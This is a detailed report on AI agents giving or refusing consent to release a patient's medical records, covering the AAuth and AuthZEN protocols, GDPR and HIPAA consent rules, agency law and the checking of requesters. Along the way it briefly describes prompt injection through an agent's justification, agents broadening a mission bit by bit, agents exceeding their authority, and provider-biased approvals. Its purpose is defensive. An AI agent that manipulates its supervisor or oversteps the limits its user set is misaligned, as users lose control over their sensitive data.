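Suppose Maria asks her agent to arrange physiotherapy, and the agent needs her scan report:

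1. The agent contacts the hospital with a token that identifies Maria.
2. The hospital returns a signed statement of the access that the agent needs.
3. The agent takes the statement to Maria's person server, along with a justification.
4. The person server decides, asking Maria if necessary, and issues an access token. If the hospital has its own policy server, the person server gets the token from there.
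5. The agent returns to the hospital with the token and collects the report.

The access token lasts an hour at most, and AAuth has no refresh tokens. Each renewal goes back through the hospital and the person server, which avoids the UMA problem of software keeping its access after the user's rules have changed.

For longer tasks, the agent can propose a mission, a plain-language description of what it intends to do. In Hardt's example, the agent plans a trip to Japan for two adults on a budget of about $5,000 and must get the itinerary approved before booking anything. Once the user approves the mission text, the person server computes a digital fingerprint of it. Later tokens carry this fingerprint, so nobody can claim that they belonged to a different mission. The server evaluates each new request against the mission and a log of what the agent has already done.

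Maria doesn't have to make these judgments herself. An April 2026 version of Hardt's protocol refers to a "decision-maker (human or AI)", which version 11 calls the supervisor. The user is the supervisor by default, but the person server can delegate the role to other software, including an AI agent that applies a policy. Hardt expects supervision to shift from people to AI as the technology matures, without changes to the protocol. But he leaves the connection between the person server and an AI supervisor to a companion specification that doesn't exist yet.

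### Getting enough information to decide

A supervisor needs to know more than the record's name and the agent's reason for wanting it. The reason is weak evidence because the agent wrote it and benefits if the user believes it. Hardt therefore requires the consent screen to show which text came from the agent and which came from the record holder. The server may not rely on the agent's text alone if the record holder has described the same access.

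An AI supervisor must receive the same labels. The labels would help it weigh the two accounts, but an instruction hidden in the justification could still influence a language model.

The user can also question the agent through the person server, in what Hardt calls a clarification chat. She might ask why it needs permission to change her calendar. The agent can answer, withdraw the request or replace it with a smaller one, such as permission only to read the calendar. Hardt recommends at most five rounds. In Chen and colleagues' example, Alice needed this kind of exchange when she received an unexplained request about a picnic.

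If the answer isn't ready, the server gives the agent an address where it can check for the result, by default every five seconds. Hardt recommends that the hospital's statement remain valid for no more than five minutes, so it will have expired if Maria takes hours to respond. The agent then gets a new statement, and the person server applies the decision Maria has already made.

AAuth also has a permission endpoint for actions that no record holder controls, such as sending an email. If Maria's agent already had a copy of the scan report, it would request permission there before emailing the report to the physiotherapist. The endpoint returns "granted", "denied" or a deferred response. But the protocol doesn't prevent an agent from sending the email without asking. Hardt acknowledges that access tokens are AAuth's only hard control, and they protect only data on remote servers.

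### Why missions are not a policy language

Hardt reserves formal rules, which a program can apply, for questions with a definite answer, such as whether an agent has permission to read a particular kind of record. He does not ask users to write missions as formal rules, because such rules are much less useful for judging whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. That judgment depends on what the user is trying to do, what has happened so far and what the agent says when questioned.

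Hardt also argues that earlier attempts to formalize permissions across organizations failed to scale. With Rich Authorization Requests, clients and servers have to agree on the fields for every kind of data. UMA stalled, he says, because the parties could not agree on what permissions meant. That is another plausible reason for UMA's slow adoption, but Hardt gives no evidence for it and is promoting an alternative.

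The argument is stronger for a vacation than for a hospital file, because health care already has shared formats for records and a fairly small number of common purposes. If the hospital has divided Maria's file sensibly, a program can easily apply the rule that her physiotherapist may see her knee scans. Ordinary language is more useful for requests that nobody foresaw, such as one from a sports researcher who wants the same scans.

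The mission is also ambiguous, so different people, or the same model on different occasions, can interpret it differently. AAuth limits the damage by letting the hospital keep its own formal rules, so the mission can only restrict access further.

An agent could also propose a modest mission and broaden it in small steps until it had permissions the user would have refused at the start. Hardt recommends that the person server show the original mission and all accepted changes whenever it asks the user about another change.

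### What carries over to outside requesters

AAuth mainly governs a user's own agents. In Hardt's design, the person server represents whoever requests access, and a separate access server represents the record holder. If the physiotherapist's agent asked for Maria's scan, the physiotherapist's person server could confirm that the physiotherapist wanted it, but it would have no reason to consult Maria.

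Maria could take part through the access server instead. In Hardt's AAuth protocol, this server can request identity claims, ask questions, and hold a request until the owner of the data approves it. Her agent could make the decisions there if the hospital let her choose the server, but AAuth leaves that choice to the record holder.

With that arrangement, some features would transfer better than others:

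| AAuth feature | Use for a request from outside |
|---|---|
| Labeled consent text | Maria sees the hospital's description of the documents separately from the insurer's reasons |
| Clarification chat | Her agent asks why the insurer needs the surgeon's notes, and the insurer can reduce its request |
| Deferred reply | The physiotherapist's software waits while Maria decides |
| Permission endpoint | It covers only what Maria's own agent wants to send |
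| Mission | It has little use, because Maria never approved the insurer's task and the access server receives only the fingerprint |

Maria could write standing instructions in place of a mission, which describes one task and ends when that task is done. Standing instructions would be harder to get right because they have to cover requesters she has never heard of and purposes she has never considered.

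### An answer of "not yet"

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, addresses the problem within organizations. Its AuthZEN working group standardizes how a service checks whether to allow an action by querying a policy engine, a program that applies access rules. Alex Olivier, a co-chair of the group, stresses that AuthZEN defines only this exchange. It doesn't define a policy language or where the engine gets its information, so an AI agent could supply some of that information.

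Until recently, the policy engine could only allow or refuse a request. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) adds a refusal that an approval could change. The OpenID Foundation (2026) describes this reply as "not yet, and here is what is required." In its example, an AI agent tries to pay a vendor more than a set limit. A manager approves the payment, and the policy engine checks the request again before the payment is made.

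If the hospital used this profile, the insurer's request for four documents could go as follows:

1. The hospital's record server asks the policy engine whether the insurer may read them. The engine refuses, but indicates that approval is possible and gives a deadline for requesting it.
2. The record server submits an approval request and receives a reference for checking its progress.
3. Maria's agent approves the scan report and the bills, and turns down the surgeon's notes and the depression records. The overall status becomes "partial".
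4. The record server asks the engine again about each approved document, with the approval attached.
5. The engine applies its current rules and allows or refuses each one.

The second check matters because Maria might have withdrawn her approval in the meantime, or the hospital might have learned that the claim was fraudulent. McGuinness treats an approval as one input to a new decision, so approval alone isn't enough to open the file.

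The approver can be a person or an automated system, so Maria's agent could fill that role. But McGuinness deliberately leaves out how approvers receive requests and act on them, so the hospital and the agent would need their own arrangement for the third step. The examples involve employees and managers, and nothing in the profile gives a patient the right to approve access to her own records.

The profile allows one approval to cover a class of later requests, such as access to a group of documents for a set period. McGuinness values this because an AI agent may need many small permissions, and a broad approval can cut interruptions by orders of magnitude. But a broad approval from Maria could let the insurer get documents created after she gave it, so her agent should limit any approval to named documents and a short period.

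The Foundation's announcement of June 15, 2026 abbreviates the profile as AARP, while the draft and Olivier's July post use ARAP, but the full name is the same in all three. The working group adopted the profile as an official draft in May, according to McGuinness in *authorization denied is no longer enough*. This gives it more standing than AAuth, but it is still not a final standard. The underlying AuthZEN interface became final in January 2026. In late November, the OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page listed no further milestone for the profile.

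### The costs of a single representative

Gropper and Hardt both give one server a central role in a person's permissions. That server collects a lot of information about Maria even if it never receives her records. Under AAuth, it receives the names of the record holders her agents contact, the access they request and often the reason. Like a list of her appointments, the record holders' names alone could reveal that she is being treated for depression.

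Hardt replies that Maria chooses the server and nobody else in the protocol can impose one. He requires the server to have appropriate access controls and to limit how long it keeps data. He also recommends that it use a different pseudonym for her with each record holder. This makes it harder for a hospital and a pharmacy to combine what they know about her, but it hides nothing from the person server.

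The server is also a valuable target, because an attacker who stole its signing key could forge identity claims at every record holder that accepts the server. Hardt requires monitoring and other security controls, and lets the server leave logins to a separate identity provider. Maria could also run her own server. With only one user, it would be a less attractive target, but she would have to secure it, and a professional host would probably do that better.

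But a professional host may have its own interests. Gropper observes that hospitals, insurers and technology vendors answer to their boards and stockholders. An insurer could offer Maria a free authorization server whose default rules favor insurers. As a remedy, Gropper proposes that hosts compete and that users be able to run the server themselves or move it and most of its policies elsewhere. HIE of One also promises to use patients' access policies only for authorizing access. Hardt's server can pass decisions to an outside service that the user selects, so the host doesn't make them alone.

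Competition protects Maria only if she can switch person servers without much trouble. In AAuth, a record holder such as the hospital recognizes her by her person server's address and an identifier that the server issued. The record holder must not match identifiers from different servers, so if she switched, the hospital would treat her as a new person until she linked her old and new identifiers in some other way. Gropper's portable policies would help her move only if the new host could read them. Moving would be harder if the old server's decisions depended on what a particular model had learned about her.

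Hardt separates the person server from the access server because combining them would mix the two sides' interests, but he also allows one organization to run both, which weakens this safeguard. He has employers in mind, whose agents and internal data already belong to the same organization. If a hospital did this for patients, one server would apply Maria's consent and the hospital's policy in a single step, and she might not be able to tell which had determined the result. A protocol can't make the hospital put her interests first, so that protection would have to come from the law.

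## Whether an agent's answer counts as the user's consent in law

Suppose Maria's agent approves the insurer's request while she is asleep, and the hospital releases the documents. If she objects the next morning, the hospital will reply that she agreed. Whether she did depends on what legally counts as consent and whether software can give it for her.

Many releases are lawful without consent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a separate legal basis for health care, so a European hospital can often send a scan to a treating physiotherapist without asking the patient. US hospitals can do the same under HIPAA, the federal health privacy rules, which also let them send an insurer what it needs for payment. In those cases the agent's "yes" indicates what Maria prefers. It matters more legally when nothing else permits the release, as with the supposed sister or an insurer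 that wants more than the claim requires.

### What the GDPR requires

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, lists four conditions for valid consent in *Consent under GDPR* (2026):

- **Freely given.** The person has a real choice and can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it.
- **Specific.** She can accept one purpose and reject another.
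- **Informed.** She learns beforehand who will use the data, what data it is, what it is for, and that she can withdraw.
- **Unambiguous.** She takes a clear affirmative action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count.

Consent to the use of health data must also be explicit. A written statement, a completed online form or an email is enough. The organization relying on the consent must prove it was valid, so a cautious hospital may reject an agent's answer or ask Maria to confirm it.

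Even Maria's own answer can fail the first condition. If the insurer won't pay for physiotherapy until she releases her unrelated depression records, she has no real choice about releasing them, and her agent can't fix that by agreeing for her.

### Whether a standing instruction is enough

The other three conditions depend largely on what Maria told her agent. She might have written, "My physiotherapist at the Elm Street clinic may see my knee scans to plan my treatment, until June." Or she might have written, "Use your judgment about my medical records."

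The Elm Street instruction looks much like consent given in advance, because Maria has named the recipient, the data, the purpose and the period, and the agent only checks whether a request matches. Krog, in a paper on consent records, treats consent under the GDPR as a legal power to grant, refuse or end a permission, and argues that engineers can build systems that carry out and record its exercise. On this view, the agent carries out a decision Maria has already made.

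The instruction "use your judgment" is a much weaker basis for consent. When the insurer writes in March, Maria knows nothing about its request, and only the agent has decided that this recipient may have these documents. The blogger ava warns of "made-up consent," a statistical guess about someone's preferences that replaces her judgment. Even an agent that always guessed correctly would have this problem, because the GDPR defines consent as an indication of the person's own wishes, and a prediction of what Maria would say doesn't come from her.

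Under section 166 of the German Civil Code, a representative's knowledge generally counts instead of the principal's. If that rule applied to AI agents, an agent that had read the insurer's privacy notice would make Maria's consent informed. Gausling (2026), in slides on AI agents and German law, rejects this argument because agents may read a notice without understanding it and the rule doesn't suit probabilistic AI.

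The objection about understanding is less persuasive, because people often don't understand what they agree to either. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reports in *Innovation opportunities* that two in five UK adults admitted to never reading cookie policies or settings. The ICO would like to see agents that compare such policies with their users' preferences. The objection about attributed knowledge is harder to answer, because section 166 presupposes a legally recognized representative.

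The GDPR has no explicit rule on representatives. MTR Legal's *Is it possible to assert data subject rights under the GDPR* explains that German civil law generally lets an agent exercise rights such as access and erasure. Mondaq's *German Court Issues GDPR Ruling On Data Subject's Consent* reports that a court in Gießen went further and accepted that a custodian could consent for the person in their care. So someone else can sometimes give a person's consent. But a custodian is a human with legal duties who acts for someone unable to decide, whereas Maria is only asleep and can decide when she wakes.

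The Elm Street instruction therefore has a reasonable chance of counting as consent, and the open-ended one has little. An instruction that covers "any physiotherapist who treats my knee" falls in between. It states a purpose and a type of data, but the EDPB requires people to know which organization is involved before they consent. The agent could meet this requirement by sending Maria the clinic's name and waiting for her to tap "approve."

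Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If Maria can approve a clinic with one message, one message should also cancel the approval and revoke any access tokens that are still valid.

### What the Spanish and UK regulators have said

Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) warns in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that an agent could give consent or enter into contracts for a user by mistake or because of an attack. It accepts that an agent's work can create new relationships between a user and a service, as long as the user knows who the other party is and the agent can't give consent automatically "without some kind of control." That wording seems to allow automatic consent by an agent that follows firm limits.

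Elsewhere the AEPD is stricter. Where a process needs it, the regulator recommends requiring an express action by the user before data goes to a third party. It also suggests dividing consent by type of data, type of processing and recipient, and using lists of what the person allows and forbids. Maria's Elm Street instruction would fit that format, but the guide addresses organizations and excludes domestic use, so it doesn't settle the position of an agent Maria runs for herself.

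In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO states that agents are not legal entities and that organizations remain responsible for what they do with personal data. It expects explicit consent to be difficult for agents that handle sensitive data, unless people have a genuine choice. Complicated data flows also make it harder to remove information after someone withdraws consent. But the ICO mainly discusses whether a person has validly agreed to an agent's use of her data, and says little about whether the agent can agree for her.

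The ICO's report on agentic AI is not formal guidance, as Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* points out. The ICO's advice on human representatives is more definite. *Asking someone to act on your behalf* tells organizations to respect a lawful authority, such as a power of attorney, if the representative can prove it, but a program that is not a legal entity can't hold such an authority.

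### Who bears the loss when the agent goes too far

Agency law distinguishes actual authority, which the principal gave the agent, from apparent authority, which an outsider reasonably believes the agent has because of something the principal said or did. Software can't be an agent in the legal sense, but lawyers use these rules to work out when its acts bind the user.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. An agent can therefore agree to a purchase for its user, but consent under privacy law has to meet conditions that a purchase agreement doesn't.

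The Kantara working group behind UMA also used agency law. It mapped the protocol's technical roles onto people and organizations that can hold legal duties, with the operator of the authorization server acting for the person whose rules it applies. This mapping is useful for AI agents too, because a hospital that can't hold a language model to a promise can still hold the company that runs it to a contract.

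Suppose Maria limited her agent to the Elm Street clinic, but it sent the surgeon's notes to the insurer. Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* that in most European civil law, an act beyond the agent's authority generally doesn't bind the principal. Maria could say that she never approved the release. But if she had told the hospital that her agent handles all requests, the hospital could argue that the agent had apparent authority. If that argument succeeded, she would have to bring a claim against the agent's provider under its contract or under product liability law, which in Europe now expressly covers software.

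The way agents log in makes this worse for her. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent today typically presents credentials its user shared, so the other side sees only the user. The hospital then can't refuse a request for exceeding the agent's authority, because it doesn't know there is a limit.

Rida suggests a remedy based on the EU's digital identity wallet, which can carry a verifiable statement such as "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y." Maria's version could allow her agent to release knee scans to one clinic until June. A hospital that checked the statement could hardly claim it was misled about the limits of the agent's authority.

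Agency law lets a principal approve an unauthorized act afterward, but consent under the GDPR has to come before the data is used. The hospital's reasonable belief in the agent's authority also doesn't prove that Maria consented. A European hospital that relied on an overreaching agent might therefore win the argument about agency and still have released the records unlawfully. A court can cancel an unauthorized purchase, but after an unauthorized disclosure it can offer Maria little beyond compensation and an order to delete the copies.

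### Existing rules for representatives and signals

Several laws already let someone other than the user, or a signal from her software, communicate a privacy choice:

| Rule | Who or what can answer | What the answer covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's authorized agents | A person or business with the consumer's permission | Requests to see, correct or delete data, or to stop its sale | In force |
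| California's opt-out signals | A browser setting or similar tool | Refusing the sale or sharing of data | In force, and browsers must offer one from January 2027 |
| HIPAA's personal representatives | A person with legal authority over the patient's health decisions | The patient's own choices about her records | In force |
| HIPAA's written authorizations | The patient or her personal representative | Release of stated records to stated recipients | In force |
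| EU machine-readable choices | Software that transmits the person's choice | Consent, refusal and some objections online | A November 2025 proposal from the European Commission |

The company that runs Maria's agent could qualify as an authorized agent in California, though the program itself could not. A business may ask for Maria's signed permission and, for some requests, ask her to confirm directly that she gave it. But the state's definition of consent mentions guardians, conservators and people with a power of attorney, not authorized agents. So the company could ask a business for Maria's data or tell it to stop selling the data, but has no clear power to agree to a disclosure. The California law also exempts most hospital records, so it doesn't govern Maria's case but can serve as a model for it.

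HIPAA's written authorization is the closest existing match for a standing instruction. It must describe the records, identify who may release and receive them, state the purpose and an expiry date or event, and carry a signature, which can be electronic. It is more flexible than the GDPR because the recipients can be a class of people. Maria could sign one in advance for her physiotherapist, and the agent could present it when a matching request arrived.

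An agent that answers the insurer's request with a broad signed authorization could leave Maria with less protection than if it had sent nothing. HIPAA normally limits a release for payment to the minimum necessary, and releasing a whole file needs specific justification. That limit doesn't apply to a release the patient has authorized.

The Commission's proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, would require websites and apps to accept choices that a person's software transmits automatically. Consent sent this way would still have to meet the GDPR's conditions. The European Parliament and the Council must both agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

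People can use California's signal only to refuse, which makes sense because a refusal requires no proof that the person understood a particular use of her data. Maria's agent has a stronger legal basis for declining or narrowing a request on its own than for approving one.

### What the Ninth Circuit decided about agents and access

In 2026 a US appeals court considered who acts when an AI agent uses a person's account. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law. In March 2026 Amazon won an order barring the assistant from Amazon accounts.

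The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, vacated the order on August 4, 2026. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the result depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and concluded that the user accesses Amazon with its help.

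*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) also quotes the limits the court set on its ruling. The holding covers only "access" under the statute, on the evidence in this case. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as in tort, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. On September 10, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity's assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

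An agent that logs in from its provider's servers might not get the same result. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could revoke Power Ventures' access even though users had shared their passwords with the company. If the hospital told the provider of Maria's agent not to access its systems, a cloud-hosted agent would look more like Power Ventures than like Comet.

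The ruling has little direct relevance to outside requesters. Comet's users wanted to shop and used their own accounts. An insurer that collects Maria's file uses its own software, so on the court's reasoning the insurer would be the one accessing the hospital's computers. The dispute would then be about whether the insurer had permission. The judges didn't consider whether an agent can grant it.

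By analogy, the "tool" reasoning could even hurt Maria. If her agent is a tool, a mistaken approval looks like her own mistake, much as if she had emailed the file to the wrong address. Under the rules on authority, the limits she set would at least matter.

### When the provider profits from disclosure

Suppose the company behind Maria's agent earns a fee whenever the insurer obtains a file. The agent could obey every clear instruction and still favor releasing the file whenever her instructions were vague. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that a lawyer who uses a client's information to trade stocks breaches that duty even if the client loses nothing.

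They doubt that courts would extend the duty to AI companies unprompted, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. They want Congress to impose the duty on developers and deployers, starting in regulated sectors such as health care and finance. Imposing it on the software would be pointless because software has no assets to pay damages.

Their proposal has four obligations, which would apply to Maria's provider roughly as follows:

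1. It tells her about the insurer's fee.
2. It does not let the fee influence the agent's answers.
3. It uses what it learns from requests only to carry out her instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else. It could not sell a list of everyone who had asked for her file.
4. It gets her explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions.

Disclosure alone would do little, because Maria would know about the fee but not which approvals it had influenced. The second obligation addresses that influence directly, but it is hard to enforce when no one can easily establish why a model approved a request. A flat ban on payments from requesters would be easier to enforce.

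The fourth obligation could make the agent much less useful if lawmakers treated every release of medical data as high-stakes. Maria would then have to approve the physiotherapist's routine request herself. Genasci Smith and colleagues intend the safeguard to be targeted, and lawmakers could keep it that way by requiring approval only for requests outside her written instructions.

In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and would forbid conduct that benefits the provider at the user's expense. It was still a discussion draft in August.

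Even with such a law, private lawsuits would catch few violations, because users can't see them and each person's loss is usually small. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want companies to report serious incidents to the FTC. But a biased agent might never cause an incident that anyone noticed. To find the bias, a regulator would need records from many users. These could show that the agent approved requests more often from insurers who paid its provider than from similar insurers who didn't.

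## Checking who is asking and why

Maria's standing instruction lets her physiotherapist at the Elm Street clinic see her knee scans. Before applying it, the agent has to establish that a message signed "Elm Street Physiotherapy" comes from the clinic. Even the real clinic could ask for too much, or misuse what it receives. Checking a requester therefore involves four separate questions:

1. **Identity.** Is the requester who they say they are?
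2. **Role.** Do they hold the role they claim, such as physiotherapist or insurer?
3. **Entitlement.** Does that role entitle them to this data?
4. **Use.** Will they use the data as they have stated?

Cryptography is a good way to verify a requester's identity, and also their role if a trustworthy body has vouched for it. It can prove that a permission from Maria is genuine, but it can't determine whether the requester is entitled to the data, because that depends on the law, on custom and on what she wants. It also can't show what the requester will do with the data later.

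Software that checks only a requester's identity can release data to someone who has no right to it. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), a draft set of OAuth rules for AI agents, forbids record holders from treating a valid signature as sufficient authorization.

### The supposed sister

Suppose the stranger signs her letter "Ana." She could establish her identity by logging in through a government identity service. An email from an address in Maria's contacts would be weaker evidence, because someone else may have broken into the account.

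It is harder for Ana to prove that she is Maria's sister, because few authorities issue digital proof of that. Sharing Maria's surname or knowing the date of her operation proves little. Maria is the best source, because she knows whether she has a sister called Ana.

Even a real sister isn't entitled to the surgeon's findings. US privacy rules allow a hospital to tell relatives involved in a patient's care what they need to know, if the patient doesn't object, but siblings have no general right to each other's records. Maria and Ana may be close, or they may not have spoken in ten years.

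No document can prove how Ana will use the news. She writes that she is worried, which may be true, but she may still pass the news to a cousin who works for Maria's employer.

The agent doesn't have to ask the questions in this order. If Maria has told it never to discuss her health with relatives, it can decline without asking Ana for identification. Asking would collect Ana's personal data unnecessarily and suggest that proof of identity might change the answer. Without such an instruction, the agent can ask Maria whether she has a sister called Ana who is allowed to know what the doctors found. If Maria says yes, the agent still has to check that the person writing is Ana.

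### Signed requests

A clinic's software can prove where a request came from by signing it. The clinic keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The software signs the request with the private key, and Maria's authorization server checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed text. Under HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard, the signature can cover the request's web address, its contents and the time of signing. The time helps the server reject an old request that somebody resends.

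A valid signature shows only that whoever controls the key signed the request. Somebody still has to connect the key to the clinic, usually by issuing a certificate. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to software by accepting an agent's identifier only if the agent can prove cryptographically that it controls it. They reject fixed API keys, the long passwords that many programs use, because anyone who copies a key can use it and the key doesn't identify the caller. They also keep credentials away from the language model, since a malicious message could trick it into revealing them.

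Two programs can also prove their identities when they open an encrypted connection. But Kasselman and colleagues point out that intermediaries such as gateways often end one connection and start another, so the proof may not reach the other program. A signature on the request itself can pass through these intermediaries with the request.

Signing also helps somewhat with the question of how the data will be used. If the insurer signs a request that says "for this claim only," and Maria's surgeon's notes later affect her premium, she has evidence of the promise.

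### Credentials for a role

A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement about the person or organization that holds it. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, completed version 2.0 of a common format in May 2025. A physiotherapist's license could work like this:

1. The licensing board checks her registration and signs a credential that states her profession, an expiry date and a public key she controls.
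2. She stores the credential in a digital wallet.
3. When her software asks for Maria's scan, Maria's server replies with a fresh random number.
4. The software sends the credential and signs the number with her private key, which shows that the credential is hers.
5. The server checks both signatures, the expiry date and the board's list of revoked licenses. It also checks that it recognizes the board.

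The last check, whether the board that issued a credential is genuine, is easy to neglect. Anyone can set up an "International Board of Knee Therapy" and issue credentials with mathematically valid signatures. So the server needs a list of genuine boards, which somebody has to maintain for every profession and country.

Some formats let the holder reveal only part of a credential, so during UMA's claims gathering the physiotherapist could prove that she is licensed without giving her name or home address.

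A license doesn't show that she treats Maria. Thousands of people hold the same license, and Maria's instruction covers only one of them. The agent has to find evidence of the relationship elsewhere, such as in Maria's calendar or the surgeon's referral. The license also doesn't show whether she is writing as a clinician or as an insurer's claims assessor, so the server may need a credential from her employer too.

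Many licensing boards offer a searchable public register instead of digital credentials. A register shows that a named physiotherapist is licensed, but an impostor can pick a name from it. It is more useful for finding contact details, so that the agent can ask the real physiotherapist whether she sent the request.

### The EU wallet's register of requesters

The EU is setting up a system for checking organizations that ask people for data. Its digital identity wallet is an app that will store documents such as identity cards, driving licenses and education records. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (2025) requires organizations that want data from wallets to register in their own country and declare what they will request and why.

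The system uses two certificates. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, explains in its *Response to ARF Discussion topics* that the access certificate shows who the organization is, and the registration certificate specifies the data it is entitled to request for a registered purpose.

Under *Wallet-Relying Party Authentication*, a design from Germany's interior ministry (BMI), the registrar does not verify whether an organization is authorized to request the data, so "entitled" overstates what registrars check. The ministry likens the organization's declaration to an ordinary privacy policy.

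The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1730*, an amendment from July 2026, takes a similar approach. Registrars must collect some of the information automatically, for transparency only, and may not require prior approval for it. That information appears to include the declared data and purposes. An insurer could therefore declare far more data than it needs and then request all of it without exceeding its registration. A registrar can suspend the insurer afterward, but some users may have sent the data by then.

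The wallet's warnings have the same weakness because they depend on the declaration. Wallet providers must inform users when an organization requests something outside its registration certificate. In BMI's *OID4VC with WRP attestations*, the wallet shows a warning but lets the request continue, in case the organization has a valid reason.

In April, the EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, recommended making registration certificates mandatory, which the original regulation had left to each country, and having software automatically detect and block excessive requests. The July amendment requires every country to provide for the certificates, but it requires only a notice to the user, not blocking. A companion regulation adopted the same day delays the rule on validating these certificates until August 2028, so users may have wallets well before they get reliable warnings.

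Most member states are expected to miss the December 24, 2026 deadline for introducing the wallets. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 would be late. Some national wallets, including Romania's, are already available, according to Liang's *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026). In early December a Latvian official said practically no country would be on time. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) adds that the Commission was still developing the certification requirements.

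Maria's hospital file isn't in her wallet, so the wallet wouldn't warn her that the insurer had asked for the surgeon's notes. The register would be more useful to her agent. Countries must publish it in a form that software can read, so the agent could confirm the insurer's official name and contact details before replying.

### When the requester is an agent

The insurer may use software to collect Maria's records. For example, its claims agent might pass the job to another company's agent, which then contacts Maria's agent. Her agent needs to know which companies are involved, because any of them might receive her records.

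OAuth token exchange, a standard from 2020, lets software trade one token for another that records who is acting for whom. Suppose the claims agent has a token showing that it acts for the insurer's claims department. The collecting agent presents this token to the insurer's authorization server, proves its own identity and receives a new token that contains:

```json
{
  "sub": "claims-department",
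  "act": {
    "sub": "collecting-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "claims-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" identifies the party for whom the software acts. The outer "act" identifies the agent currently acting, and the inner one identifies the agent that acted before it. Under the standard, servers base access decisions on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors only as information. Maria's agent could still use the earlier names to question the insurer, and an auditor could use them to trace the request.

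Kumar's draft adds limits to each exchange. The new token can't cover more or last longer than the old one, and only the agent that receives it can use it. Kumar also recommends limiting the number of links and making it possible to cancel every token derived from the original permission.

If a token has no "act" entry, Maria's agent can't tell whether the claims department is acting directly or software is acting in its name, which the standard calls impersonation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends that agents instead prove what authority they have and remain identifiable as agents.

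A link can also be missing between companies. Suppose the collecting agent proves its own identity but offers only a written claim that it works for the insurer. Kumar considers that insufficient. Maria's agent should then treat the last party it can verify, a document-collection company she has never heard of, as the recipient. It should release nothing until the insurer confirms the arrangement.

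Even a complete chain depends on the server that issued the token. South observes that OAuth works well for agents within one organization but may fall short across several. Maria's server would have to decide whether to trust the insurer's server.

The chain also doesn't show that Maria has agreed to anything. If the collecting agent writes that she has already consented, her agent should look for her approval in its own records. Kumar warns that treating an agent's assertion as consent lets a party approve its own request.

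### How impostors fooled human staff

In *GDPArrrrr* (2019), James Pavur and Casey Knerr tested how organizations check identity when someone uses the GDPR's right to see their own data. With Knerr's consent, Pavur sent requests in her name to 150 organizations from a new Gmail account. He began with her name, email addresses and phone numbers, which an attacker could find or guess. After 75 requests, he used what he had learned to strengthen the next 75.

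The letter pressured its readers. It mentioned the law's one-month deadline and asked about past data breaches, to suggest that a lawsuit might follow. It offered proof of identity only through a secure online portal, which many smaller organizations lacked.

Inside Cybersecurity reports that 83 of the 150 organizations held data about Knerr. Their responses included the following:

| Response | Approximate share |
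|---|---|
| Sent sensitive data without checking identity | 25% |
| Asked for proof that an attacker could easily steal or forge | 15% |
| Asked for proof beyond this attacker's reach | 40% |
| Wrongly said they held no data | 5% |
| Misread the request and deleted her account | 3% |

Some organizations lowered their requirements when Pavur objected. A gaming company asked him to log in, but sent the data after he said he had forgotten the password. A British rail operator asked for a copy of a passport, but accepted a postmarked envelope instead. One security firm that had never dealt with Knerr sent Pavur her leaked passwords, which still worked on at least ten accounts, including an online bank.

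The percentages are rough, because the study had one victim and the researchers chose the organizations informally. Success rates in other studies vary widely. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy laws, cites one study in which false requests succeeded at 10 of 14 organizations and another with 15 of 55.

Maria's agent might never see an attack like this, because the impostor would write to the hospital as Maria. The agent could help only if the hospital asked it to confirm such requests. For requests that do reach the agent, the study suggests that it should not accept weaker proof when a requester complains, and should not treat personal details as proof of identity. Pavur obtained records of Knerr's train journeys, hotel stays and purchases, which could have made his next letter more convincing.

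Criminals have also posed as police. US law lets technology companies disclose customer data without a court order if they believe in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. Police ask for data in these cases through emergency data requests. In March 2022, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customers' details, such as addresses and phone numbers, to hackers who forged these requests.

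The security journalist Brian Krebs described how criminals sent emergency requests for user data from hacked police email accounts. The addresses were genuine, so checking them did not expose the fraud, and the supposed emergency discouraged staff from investigating further. In November 2024 the FBI warned companies that criminals were selling stolen government email credentials and discussing this method.

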